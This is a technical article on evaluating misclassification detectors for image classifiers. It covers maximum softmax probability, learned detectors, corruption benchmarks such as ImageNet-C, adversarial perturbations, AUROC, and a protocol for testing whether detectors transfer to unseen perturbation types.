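# Testing whether a misclassification detector generalises to perturbation types it was not trained on

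## Misclassification detectors and the perturbations they face

A misclassification detector estimates how likely a classifier's prediction on a given input is to be wrong. It is also called a failure predictor, failure detector or error predictor. It runs alongside the classifier, and when its score crosses a threshold, the system withholds the prediction, raises an alarm or passes the case to a person. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) describes such an arrangement for hospitals, where scans with doubtful predictions go to a human expert.

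Image classifiers make more mistakes on altered images, such as those affected by sensor noise in low light, blur from a moving camera, fog, heavy compression, or tiny changes computed by an attacker. Many misclassification detectors learn from examples of these mistakes. A detector trained on noisy images may or may not recognise errors caused by fog, so this needs a dedicated test.

### The task

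Let f be a trained classifier, x an input image and y its true label. The failure label z is 1 when f(x) differs from y, and 0 otherwise. A detector assigns each input a score s(x), and a good detector gives higher scores to inputs with z = 1 than to those with z = 0. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines the same task with the sign reversed. Its score measures confidence, and the system filters out predictions that score below a threshold. Below, a higher s(x) means a more suspect prediction.

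The classifier stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change during the detector's training or testing. This matters because z depends on f. A different network gets different images wrong, so the ideal detector for it is different too. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a detection method that modifies the classifier also changes the set of failures it is tested on, which distorts comparisons with other methods. It could even make the classifier worse by adding errors that are easy to detect, and get a better detection score as a result.

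### Wrong, perturbed or out of distribution

Whether a prediction is wrong is a different question from whether the image has been perturbed or comes from outside the training distribution. Suppose an animal classifier labels two photographs "dog". The first shows a badly blurred dog, so the prediction is correct although the image is perturbed. Whether that image is also outside the training distribution depends on how much blur counts as normal. The second is a sharp picture of a cat from the same collection as the training images, so the prediction is wrong although the image is unperturbed and in distribution. A perfect blur detector would reject the correct prediction and accept the wrong one.

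Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated error detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as separate problems, but later work often treated them as one. Jaeger and colleagues complain that OOD researchers say they aim to catch a classifier's failures, but then test against an "outlier" label that ignores whether the classifier was right.

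Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rose from 1 to 4. No brightness level was an obvious border of the training distribution, and the network still recognised some pictures at the strongest setting. They then used the known labels to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on 27 OOD datasets and two network architectures, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. When the OOD images belonged to classes the network had never learned, the median share was below 93%, because the detector accepts every in-distribution image, including those the network misclassifies. On corrupted and attacked images the share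 was lower, and the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

Part of the confusion comes from the breadth of the term "out of distribution" (OOD). Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, divide it into covariate shift, which alters the image but leaves its label valid, and semantic shift, which introduces classes the classifier does not have. All the perturbations discussed here, including noise and blur, are covariate shifts. Under semantic shift, every prediction on a new image is an error, so error detection and OOD detection should flag the same new images. Under covariate shift, the classifier can still be right about an altered image, so the two tasks no longer match.

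Detecting the perturbation itself is another separate task. In an experiment from *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), one method's uncertainty score separated handwritten digits shifted three pixels to the right from their unshifted originals quite well, with an AUROC of 0.875 (explained below; chance is 0.5). The classifier got about 60% of the shifted digits right, but this AUROC doesn't measure how well the score separates those digits from the ones it got wrong.

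Safety engineers have begun to design separate monitors for different problems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) assigns different monitors to operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs and faulty model behaviour, using runway detection during landing as its test case. Misclassification detection belongs in the third category.

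### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which the classifier already produces. A classification network computes one raw value, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and an image produces the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier predicts "cat", the MSP is 0.66, and the detector score is s(x) = 1 − 0.66 = 0.34.

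The classifier also labels a second image, with logits 4.0, 1.0 and 0.0, as a cat, giving an MSP of 0.94 and a score of 0.06. MSP therefore ranks the first prediction as more likely to be wrong. If the second image actually shows a fox, MSP has missed a confident error.

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced MSP as a baseline in 2016 and found that its values are poor estimates of the probability that a prediction is correct. Their MNIST classifier, trained on handwritten digits, gave random noise a confidence of 91%, and on CIFAR-10 the average MSP of wrong predictions was 80%. MSP still ranked predictions usefully, separating errors from correct answers on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.93. Bernhardt and colleagues use a toy example to show why these findings are compatible. They compared a model with accurate confidences to a second model with the same confidences compressed into the range from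 0.9 to 1. The second model was wildly overconfident, but the order of its predictions had not changed, so both models had an AUROC of 0.82.

MSP is still the usual baseline, and it has been hard to beat. It performed best overall in the large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues (2022), and none of the more advanced scores that Bernhardt and colleagues (2022) tested on six medical datasets consistently outperformed it. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain geometrically what MSP misses. Around any given image, a small change in the network's hidden features affects MSP only if it has a component along one particular direction. In the vision transformer they studied, MSP therefore does not respond to changes in the other 767 of 768 dimensions, to a first approximation. Their detector, CANARY, adds a signal from those dimensions. It matched or improved on MSP's AUROC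 in 379 of 385 tests on shifted images and fell very slightly short in the other six.

### Learned detectors and their supply of errors

MSP and other formulas that use only the output probabilities, such as their entropy, need no training. CANARY, which Shin and Kim call training-free, needs slightly more fitting. It stores the hidden features of training images that the classifier got right, measures how far a new image lies from its neighbours in the predicted class, and combines that distance with MSP. It uses labelled errors on clean images only to tune the relative weight of the distance and MSP.

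A learned detector, by contrast, is a model whose parameters someone fits to examples of the classifier being right and wrong. Designs differ in what they take as input:

- **The image.** Han and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, train a second full-sized network, the "mentor", on the same pictures that the frozen "mentee" classifies. One branch of the mentor imitates the mentee's logits and another predicts whether the mentee is right.
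- **Hidden features.** ConfidNet, from Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, is a small network that starts from the classifier's last hidden layer. It estimates the probability that the classifier gave to the *true* class. Had the first image above been a fox, the training target would have been 0.10. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, work from the image and text embeddings of a frozen vision-language model, and train directly on right versus wrong.
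- **Output probabilities.** Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, learn which patterns of class probabilities tend to accompany mistakes.

The choice of input is likely to affect how well a detector generalises. Raw pixels contain the texture of the noise, so a detector trained on them can learn to respond to that texture instead of the error. A detector given only three output probabilities has much less opportunity to do this.

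Every learned detector needs labelled errors, and accurate classifiers make few. The CIFAR-10 network of Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the classifier's own training set, and also tried training it on a held-out 10% of the data. On MNIST, using the held-out set made the detector much worse. For one small network, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors fell from 57% to 33%. When a classifier is accurate, a small held-out set does not contain more errors than the training set. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier labelled 96% of the training images correctly but only 66% of the held-out ones, using the held-out set helped very slightly.

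Perturbing the images can relieve the shortage of errors. Han and Zhang's CIFAR-10 mentee is 96.98% accurate, so it makes only about 300 errors on the 10,000 clean test images. They produce more by corrupting and attacking those images, running the frozen mentee on the results and comparing its predictions with the original labels. They use 70% of the original images, with their perturbed versions, to train the detector and the rest to test it, so no image appears in both sets.

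Correct predictions usually outnumber errors, so training can push a detector towards accepting every prediction. To prevent this, Han and Zhang fill each training batch with equal numbers of correct predictions and errors. Lafon and colleagues instead multiply the loss on each error by w = ln(1 + correct/wrong), where correct and wrong are the counts in that batch. With 90 correct predictions and 10 errors, w is ln 10, or about 2.3.

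### The standard corruptions

Most tests take their corruptions from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The paper introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five severities each to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This produces 75 altered versions of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The types fall into four families, each with one additional type outside the standard 15.

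| Family | Standard types | Additional type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturate |

Some papers therefore count 19 types, as *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) does for CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the benchmark to test classifiers that had not been trained on its corruptions, and supplied the four extra types so that researchers could tune their methods without using the other 15. Detector researchers do not always follow this division. Han and Zhang use only the four extra types as corruptions in both training and testing, at severity 1 by default.

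Two properties of these images affect any claim about unseen perturbation types. ImageNet-C stores all its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also carries a trace of JPEG compression, and the types are not perfectly separate. Severity also ranges from barely visible to so extreme that the true label y becomes doubtful, and with it the failure label z, which depends on y. Guérin and colleagues show a dog so overexposed that they ask whether it should still count as a dog.

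### Adversarial attacks

Unlike corruption functions, adversarial attacks use the classifier to choose the perturbation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by a fixed small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, limiting each pixel's total change to ε after every step. Han and Zhang set ε to 1/255 by default, which is one brightness level in an ordinary digital image and too small for a person to notice. They keep attacked images that the mentee still classifies correctly and label them as correct, so an image is not labelled wrong merely because it was attacked.

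### AUROC and balanced accuracy

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counted as half. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) sets out this definition in a study that includes confidence scores for a frozen network on ImageNet-C. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. Balanced accuracy, which requires a threshold, is the mean of the share of errors that the detector flags and the share of correct predictions that it does not flag. Han and Zhang report it as "accuracy". Jaeger and colleagues prefer a risk-coverage measure, which also takes the classifier's own accuracy into account.

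Consider six predictions with invented scores.

| Image | Condition | Prediction | s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clean | correct | 0.05 |
| B | clean | correct | 0.10 |
| C | clean | wrong | 0.30 |
| D | noisy | correct | 0.30 |
| E | blurred | correct | 0.45 |
| F | blurred | wrong | 0.60 |

The two errors, C and F, and the four correct predictions make eight pairs. F scores above all four correct predictions, for 4 points. C scores above A and B, ties with D and scores below E, for 2.5 points. The AUROC is 6.5/8, or 0.81.

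With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only F. It catches one of the two errors and flags none of the four correct predictions, so its balanced accuracy is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 also flags E, which is a correct prediction, and balanced accuracy drops to (0.5 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625, though the scores and the AUROC are unchanged. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right on four of these six predictions and on 97% of the clean images given to Han and Zhang's CIFAR-10 mentee. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 in both cases.

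The same six scores can be used to separate the perturbed images D, E and F from the clean ones. The perturbed image scores higher in eight of the nine perturbed-clean pairs and ties in one, giving an AUROC of 0.94, so the detector looks better at finding perturbations than at finding errors. A perfect perturbation detector would flag exactly D, E and F. It would catch one of the two errors but also reject two of the four correct predictions, so its balanced accuracy as a misclassification detector would be 0.5, which is chance level.

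## Why detectors are trained and tested one perturbation type at a time

A common way to test a detector on noisy images is to add noise to a set of images, train the detector on some of them and test it on the rest. There are good reasons to do this, but the score does not show how the detector would do on blurred images. A detector can score highly by relying on a cue that would mislead it under blur.

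### Perturbations supply the errors

One reason is that errors on clean images are scarce. Han and Zhang's CIFAR-10 classifier makes roughly 300, which their 70/30 split divides into about 211 for training and 91 for testing. *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (Gorbett and Blanchard, 2020) had 475 clean errors on the same dataset.

Having so few errors is a problem for both training and testing. If a detector catches 70% of 91 errors, the standard error is about five percentage points, which is too large to reliably compare two similar detectors. In training, balanced batches offset the imbalance by repeating the same errors, so each of the 211 errors has to appear about 32 times to match the 6,789 correct predictions.

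Perturbing the images can produce many more misclassified examples. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy falls from 93.84% on clean test images to 68.17% after an FGSM attack. This raises the number of errors on the same 10,000 images from 616 to 3,183. In 2019, Corbière and colleagues had already suggested generating errors artificially as a next step for ConfidNet.

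Only accurate classifiers have this shortage of errors. Han and Zhang's ImageNet classifier is 76.13% accurate, so it makes about 12,000 errors on the 50,000 clean validation images. Lafon and colleagues tested detectors on CLIP, a vision-language model that, without extra training, correctly classifies only 35.8% of the satellite images in the EuroSAT dataset.

A shortage of classifier errors is also a reason to perturb images, but it doesn't justify using only one type of perturbation, since a researcher could just as well pool noise, blur and fog.

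### What separate scores show

The standard benchmarks already separate perturbations by type and severity, so scoring each one separately takes almost no extra work. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira and Guiochet, 2021) divides 79 test datasets into five categories, including noise and adversarial attacks.

Separate scores are also more informative than a pooled one, which can hide large differences that cancel out. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) has an example from out-of-distribution detection, covering 22 types of corruption. Geometric changes and blur multiplied one detector's false-positive rate by about five on two datasets and slightly lowered it on two others. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) combine ordinary images with one threat at a time to identify distinct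 failures of a monitor. They add that a network is unlikely to face several threats at once.

However, researchers can report a detector's results for each perturbation type without training it on one type at a time. Dadalto and colleagues fitted their detector only to errors on clean CIFAR-10 images, then plotted its results separately for each of 19 corruption types.

The better argument for training and testing on the same type is that it shows what is achievable. If a detector trained on errors in fog cannot recognise other errors in fog, its inputs may not contain the necessary information, and there is little point in testing whether a detector trained on noise would do better. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, treat same-type results this way for one of the methods they compare, which needs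 examples of the unusual or attacked images it should detect. They regard its score as an upper bound when those examples come from the dataset used in the test, and as the realistic case when the examples come from a different dataset.

### When the hazard is known in advance

Some systems face one dominant perturbation. Images from a camera above a fast conveyor belt mostly have motion blur, and a harbour camera may often record fog. In one of their experiments on choosing a detector's threshold, Dang and colleagues use images that include examples of the threat in the test, as an operator might after a safety analysis had identified that threat. Such an operator needs to know how well the detector works on that perturbation, which a same-type test measures.

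Dang and colleagues also object that monitors exist mainly to deal with hazards that nobody foresaw. They add that engineers who have examples of a hazard would normally add them to the classifier's own training data, and the detector would then need retraining too.

Training and testing a detector on the same perturbation type was still an improvement on earlier practice. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues found that researchers tested confidence scores for failure detection almost exclusively on unshifted images, which leaves out most causes of failure.

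### A cue that reverses between noise and blur

Suppose a detector computes its score from two measurements. The first, u, is real evidence of an error, such as hidden features that fit two classes about equally well. The second, v, is high-frequency energy (how sharply neighbouring pixels differ) relative to a typical clean image. Noise makes v positive and blur makes it negative. After training on noisy images, the detector uses the score s = u + 2v. The numbers below are invented.

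| Image | Prediction | u | v | s = u + 2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | correct | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Noisy | wrong | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Blurred | correct | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Blurred | wrong | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

Under noise, the wrong prediction gets the higher score, so the AUROC for this pair is 1. Under blur, the wrong prediction gets the lower score and the AUROC is 0, which is worse than guessing. Using u alone would order both pairs correctly.

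Testing on more noisy images would not reveal the problem, because the worse detector, which uses v, looks better on noise. The scores of the two noisy images differ by 1.1 with v and by only 0.3 without it. When the measurements vary a little from image to image, the larger gap can mean fewer ranking mistakes. A researcher who compared the two detectors on noise alone would have good reason to keep v.

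### How v becomes useful in training

Training gives weight to v only if v tends to differ between errors and correct predictions. If all the images have noise of the same strength, v varies mainly with image content (grass has more fine detail than sky), so it may be of little use for detecting errors.

Mixing severities changes this. Suppose a test set has 1,000 mildly noisy images with 100 errors and 1,000 very noisy ones with 600 errors, and v depends only on the strength of the noise. The very noisy group contains 600 of the 700 errors but only 400 of the 1,300 correct predictions. Ranking all the images by v gives an AUROC of 0.77, even though v can't distinguish errors from correct predictions within either group.

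Adding clean images has the same effect, because the classifier makes fewer mistakes on them. Suppose a test combines the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images with their FGSM versions, and a detector recognises attacked images perfectly but can't tell errors from correct predictions within either group. Given the classifier accuracies that Lee and colleagues report, the detector's AUROC for finding errors would be 0.71. If AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, replaced FGSM, the AUROC would be 0.97, because the classifier gets only six of the 10,000 attacked images right.

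Recognising a corruption is often easy. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) describes a system that identifies the type of corruption from an image's Fourier spectrum, which shows how much energy the image has at each spatial frequency. It needs few training samples, but they must include some from every type. Lee and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones, using gradients from the classifier. Averaged over the five severities, accuracy ranged from 98.5% for brightness to 99.9% for zoom blur.

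Models trained to find errors do pick up such cues. In an experiment from *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), half the test images had Gaussian noise. The classifier's accuracy was 48.9% overall and 43.0% on the noisy half. The researchers fitted a linear model for each class to capture the classifier's failures, and these models picked up on the noise. This suited their purpose, which was to discover the kinds of image the classifier tended to get wrong. A misclassification detector that did the same would have learned something close to v. The noise was not the only cue, since some of the images the models ranked as hardest were clean.

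Qu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation*, try to prevent this kind of learning during training. They note that a detector fine-tuned on an extra set of perturbed images can overfit to that set. At each step, their method makes a trial update to the detector's parameters φ using one batch, giving φ′ = φ − α∇L₁(φ), where L₁ is the loss on that batch and α is the step size. It then measures the loss L₂(φ′) on a second batch, chosen to have a different distribution, and updates φ itself to reduce L₁(φ) + L₂(φ′). If the first batch were noisy and the second blurred, putting more weight on v would lower L₁ and raise L₂, so the method would discourage it.

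### A perfect score on ImageNet-C

The 2020 study by Gorbett and Blanchard shows how much the choice of test images matters. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups with a flat boundary, to detect a frozen classifier's errors. The SVM's inputs were the values in the classifier's last hidden layer and the classifier's sorted softmax probabilities. They trained and tested a separate SVM for each source of errors, using five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

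Tiny ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with 200 classes and smaller images.

| Dataset | Clean errors: MSP | Clean errors: SVM | Corrupted errors: MSP | Corrupted errors: SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.945 | 0.982 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.994 |
| ImageNet | 0.853 | 0.898 | 0.927 | 1.0 |

The paper's table labels the 0.898 as area under the precision-recall curve. Two column headings appear to be swapped, because the abstract gives 0.941, from the same column, as the overall AUROC.

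The SVM scored a perfect 1.0 on ImageNet-C, against 0.927 for MSP. Its lead was smaller on ordinary misclassifications, where it scored 0.898 and MSP scored 0.853. That lead was close to zero on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny ImageNet the SVM did slightly worse than MSP.

The comparison images probably explain this. In the corruption tests, the positives were corrupted images that the classifier got wrong, and the negatives were clean images that it got right. Gorbett and Blanchard sensibly did not count corrupted images that it got right as positives, because they did not want the detector to reject images that the classifier could handle. But they did not add these images to the negatives either, so the SVM was not penalised for rejecting them. An SVM that perfectly separated corrupted images from clean ones, with no information about the classifier's errors, would have scored 1.0, but in use it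 would reject every correct prediction on a corrupted image.

Another of their experiments shows that the SVM had the information to do this. They trained one to separate corrupted images that the CIFAR-10 classifier got wrong from clean images that it got wrong. Because every image was misclassified, detecting errors could not help separate the two groups. The SVM's AUROC was 1.0, and MSP's was 0.530, close to chance. The test was small, with only 475 misclassified clean images.

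Gorbett and Blanchard also ran a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10, with correctly classified corrupted images as the negatives and misclassified corrupted images as the positives. The AUROC was 0.956, the lowest in that set of comparisons but still high, so the hidden features seem to contain real information about errors on corrupted images. Part of the 0.956 could still come from severity, because the images covered all five severity levels and the classifier makes more mistakes at the higher ones. There was no equivalent check for the perfect ImageNet-C score.

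The choice of negatives can reverse a ranking of methods. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared MSP with GradNorm, a gradient-based score, in an out-of-distribution test. MSP's false-positive rate was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all the ImageNet validation images counted as negatives, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

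### One detector for several sources of error

Gorbett and Blanchard also trained a single SVM on all their sources of error together: clean misclassifications, corruptions, adversarial attacks and images from unfamiliar classes. Its AUROC was higher than MSP's on CIFAR-10 (0.969 against 0.925), Tiny ImageNet (0.931 against 0.886) and ImageNet (0.941 against 0.881). This is good evidence that one linear boundary can handle several known sources of error at once.

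Every source appeared in both the training and the test data, so the pooled experiment doesn't test the detector on unseen perturbations. The negatives were also still clean, correctly classified images. Pooling the sources doesn't remove the shortcut. A linear score with only u and v could not use v to flag both noise and blur, because they move v in opposite directions. But the ImageNet SVM had 2,048 hidden features, and if one of them rises with noise and another with blur, the SVM can give positive weight to both.

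The combined detector's overall score hid its failure on PGD attacks. Gorbett and Blanchard found this by examining its mistakes, and concluded that PGD attacks need a separate model. The classifier's average MSP was close to 100% on PGD images, compared with 80% on the ImageNet images it classified correctly. Yet MSP has a reported AUROC of 0.990 for detecting PGD on ImageNet. Both figures can be right only if the test treated high confidence as suspicious, the reverse of the usual rule. This is the noise-and-blur problem in real data. Each same-type test can use whichever direction works, but a deployed detector has to use one rule for every image.

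In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, Gorbett and Blanchard trained the SVM on three sources of error and tested it on a fourth, unseen source. The AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.822 on FGSM, from 0.998 to 0.952 on corruptions, and from 1.0 to 0.987 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the classifier's classes. The detector retained some ability to handle new sources. But the experiment withheld all the corruptions together, so it does not test whether training on noise prepares a detector for blur. A general ability to tell clean images from unusual ones could also account for much of the 0.952.

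Han and Zhang's later design avoids the mismatch between clean and corrupted images because each perturbed test set contains right and wrong predictions under the same perturbation. A detector that only recognised speckle noise would perform at chance on the speckle-noise set. To find out whether a detector's other cues still work under different perturbations, Han and Zhang also test it on the remaining sets.

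## Training on one perturbation type and testing on the others

A researcher has to train a detector on noise alone and score it on blurred images to find out whether it catches errors on a perturbation type it wasn't trained on. Doing this for every pair of perturbation types produces a transfer matrix, with a row for each training type and a column for each test type. The diagonal cells contain the scores for detectors tested on the same type they were trained on, and the other cells contain the scores on unseen types.

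### Two precedents from 2018

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 classifiers from scratch, each on photographs with one kind of distortion, and tested every network on all the distortions. The networks beat human observers on the distortion they had trained on. On the others, the training helped slightly in a few cases and made performance worse in some. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned black or white) performed at chance on uniform noise (a random amount added to each pixel), although the two look much alike to people.

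*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) introduced OD-test, which tests outlier detectors, also called OOD detectors, on outliers from a dataset not used in training. The usual test uses two datasets, a source of ordinary images and a set of outliers, and the detector meets the same outliers in training and testing. OD-test adds a third dataset. The detector learns to separate the source images from a validation outlier set, and the researchers then measure its accuracy on fresh source images mixed with outliers from the third dataset. They repeat this for every suitable combination of datasets and average the results. A detector that thresholds MSP learns only the threshold, so a threshold chosen using the validation outliers has to work on the third dataset.

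An ordinary neural network trained to separate the source from the validation outliers was almost perfect on those two datasets, averaged over 46 pairs. In OD-test, which takes the test outliers from a third dataset, its accuracy averaged 68% over 308 triplets, where guessing would give 50%. The best method on high-dimensional images averaged below 80%. In general, the methods with the most freedom to fit the validation outliers had the most inflated scores in the two-dataset test.

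In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested outlier detectors on five kinds of shift, including corruptions and adversarial attacks. On a vision transformer, a score called ViM had an AUROC of 0.958 for separating ordinary images from images of unfamiliar classes, but only 0.569 for separating ordinary images from attacked ones.

None of these experiments measures misclassification detection, but the OD-test design is easy to adapt to it by replacing the outlier sets with perturbation types and the outlier label with the failure label z.

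### The protocol

The inputs are a frozen classifier f, a set of labelled source images that f did not train on, and K perturbation types.

1. Split the source images into training, validation and test parts. All versions of an image stay in the same part.
2. Apply every perturbation type to the images in every part, at the same severity levels.
3. Run f on each perturbed image and record the failure label z.
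4. For each type i, train a detector on the training images with perturbation i.
5. Choose that detector's hyperparameters, stopping point and threshold without using the types it will face as unseen.
6. Score the detector on the test images of every type j, and enter the AUROC in cell M(i, j).
7. Repeat the experiment with new random seeds, and report the mean and spread of each cell.

Using 15 perturbation types and five seeds requires training 75 detectors and computing 1,125 scores. The classifier is frozen, so its predictions on the corrupted images need computing only once.

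### Why the split comes first

Suppose a photograph shows a cat half hidden by a curtain. The classifier gets the noisy version wrong and probably the blurred version too. If the detector is trained on the noisy version and tested on the blurred one, it can flag the blurred one by recognising the picture.

Suppose 20% of the pictures are hard, and the classifier gets a perturbed hard picture wrong 90% of the time and a perturbed easy one wrong 10% of the time, independently for each perturbation. Suppose also that a detector has memorised which pictures the classifier got wrong under noise and has learned nothing else. On blurred versions of the same pictures, it flags 65% of the errors and 12% of the correct predictions, for an AUROC of 0.77. On new pictures, its AUROC would be 0.5. The leak therefore inflates the off-diagonal cells, which the experiment is meant to measure.

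Studies of classifiers have measured leaks of this kind. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on test images that have a near-duplicate in the training set with its accuracy on the remaining test images. On three published splits, accuracy was about 16, 22 and 2 percentage points higher on the images with near-duplicates. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) cites a study of retinal scans in which splitting by image, instead of by patient or scan volume, inflated accuracy by 5 to 30%. All medical images of one patient should therefore be in the same split.

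A simple way to keep all versions of an image in the same group is to assign them by a hash of the image's identifier, a calculation that always gives the same result for the same identifier. Movahhedrad and colleagues used this method to divide 1,000 ImageNet validation images into groups of 342, 316 and 342, keeping all 45 corrupted versions of each image in its group.

### Perturbing, labelling and training

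Every perturbation type should be applied to the same source images. If the fog set contained different photographs from the noise set, a low score on fog could be due to harder photographs rather than the fog itself.

File format can also reveal the perturbation type. The images in ImageNet-C are JPEGs, so researchers who add their own corruption should save the corrupted images with the same compression. Otherwise the detector can recognise the new type by its lack of JPEG artefacts.

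The labels have to come from running the classifier on the perturbed images, because labels reused from the clean images would miss the errors that the perturbation causes. Within each cell of a transfer matrix, the errors and the correct predictions should have the same perturbation, ideally at the same severity. The error-detection test for corruptions by Guille-Escuret and colleagues instead compares misclassified corrupted images with correctly classified clean ones, as does Gorbett and Blanchard's test on ImageNet-C.

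Testing a detector across perturbation types requires perturbations that leave the classifier with enough of both correct and incorrect predictions. In one benchmark, a PGD attack reduced a vision transformer's accuracy from 85.3% to 0.4%. Ten thousand such images would contain about 40 correct predictions, too few for a precise AUROC, so a weaker attack would be more useful.

The detectors also need comparable training. If noise causes 6,000 errors and a change in brightness causes 700, the noise-trained detector has far more errors to learn from, and its better scores may be due to that rather than the type of perturbation. Sampling the same number of errors and correct predictions for each type removes this difference. Training time matters too. Geirhos and colleagues found that adding uniform noise to networks' training data improved their results on some other distortions, but these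 networks had also trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 100. A network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with the extra epochs, so the researchers concluded that longer training might explain much of the gain.

### Choosing settings without the test types

Suppose a researcher trains ten detectors on noise, each with a different learning rate, and keeps the one that does best on blur. The blur score is then no longer a test on an unseen type, because the researcher used it to choose the detector.

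Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how such choices affect classifiers that train on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and are then tested on a new one. Choosing the settings on the test domain, which they call oracle selection, raised average accuracy by about two points. The effect was much larger on Colored MNIST, a dataset in which colour is a misleading clue to the digit's label. With settings chosen on the training domains, invariant risk minimisation, a method designed to ignore such clues, reached 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. With oracle selection, they reached 70.2% and 58.5%, so the method's lead of almost 12 points depended on access to the test domain.

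Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as valid benchmarking. They ask researchers to label any results obtained this way and to limit access to the test data. For their own oracle results, they allowed each algorithm 20 queries, one for each combination of settings, and did not use early stopping.

There are three ways to choose settings without the test types:

- **Validation images with the training perturbation.** This is simple and needs no other type. However, it favours whatever works on that perturbation, including shortcuts such as the high-frequency cue that reverses under blur.
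- **Cross-validation over several training types.** The researcher leaves out each training type in turn and picks the settings with the best average on the omitted types. This is impossible with a single training type. It also did worse than ordinary validation in the experiments of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, where average accuracy for ordinary training was 63.8% against 67.0%, although Colored MNIST accounts for most of that difference.
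- **A reserved validation type.** *OoD-Bench* (2021) chooses settings on a domain that is neither a training nor a test domain, and *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) sets aside a validation environment for the same purpose. A noise-trained detector could, for example, use changes in contrast for validation and blur for testing.

Reserving one perturbation type for validation seems the best choice for a transfer matrix because it can expose a shortcut before the final test. The reserved type should not closely resemble a test type, since validating on Gaussian blur would reveal a lot about defocus blur. Using several different test types also limits the damage from any peeking at them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that it is harder to tune a model to many test domains than to one.

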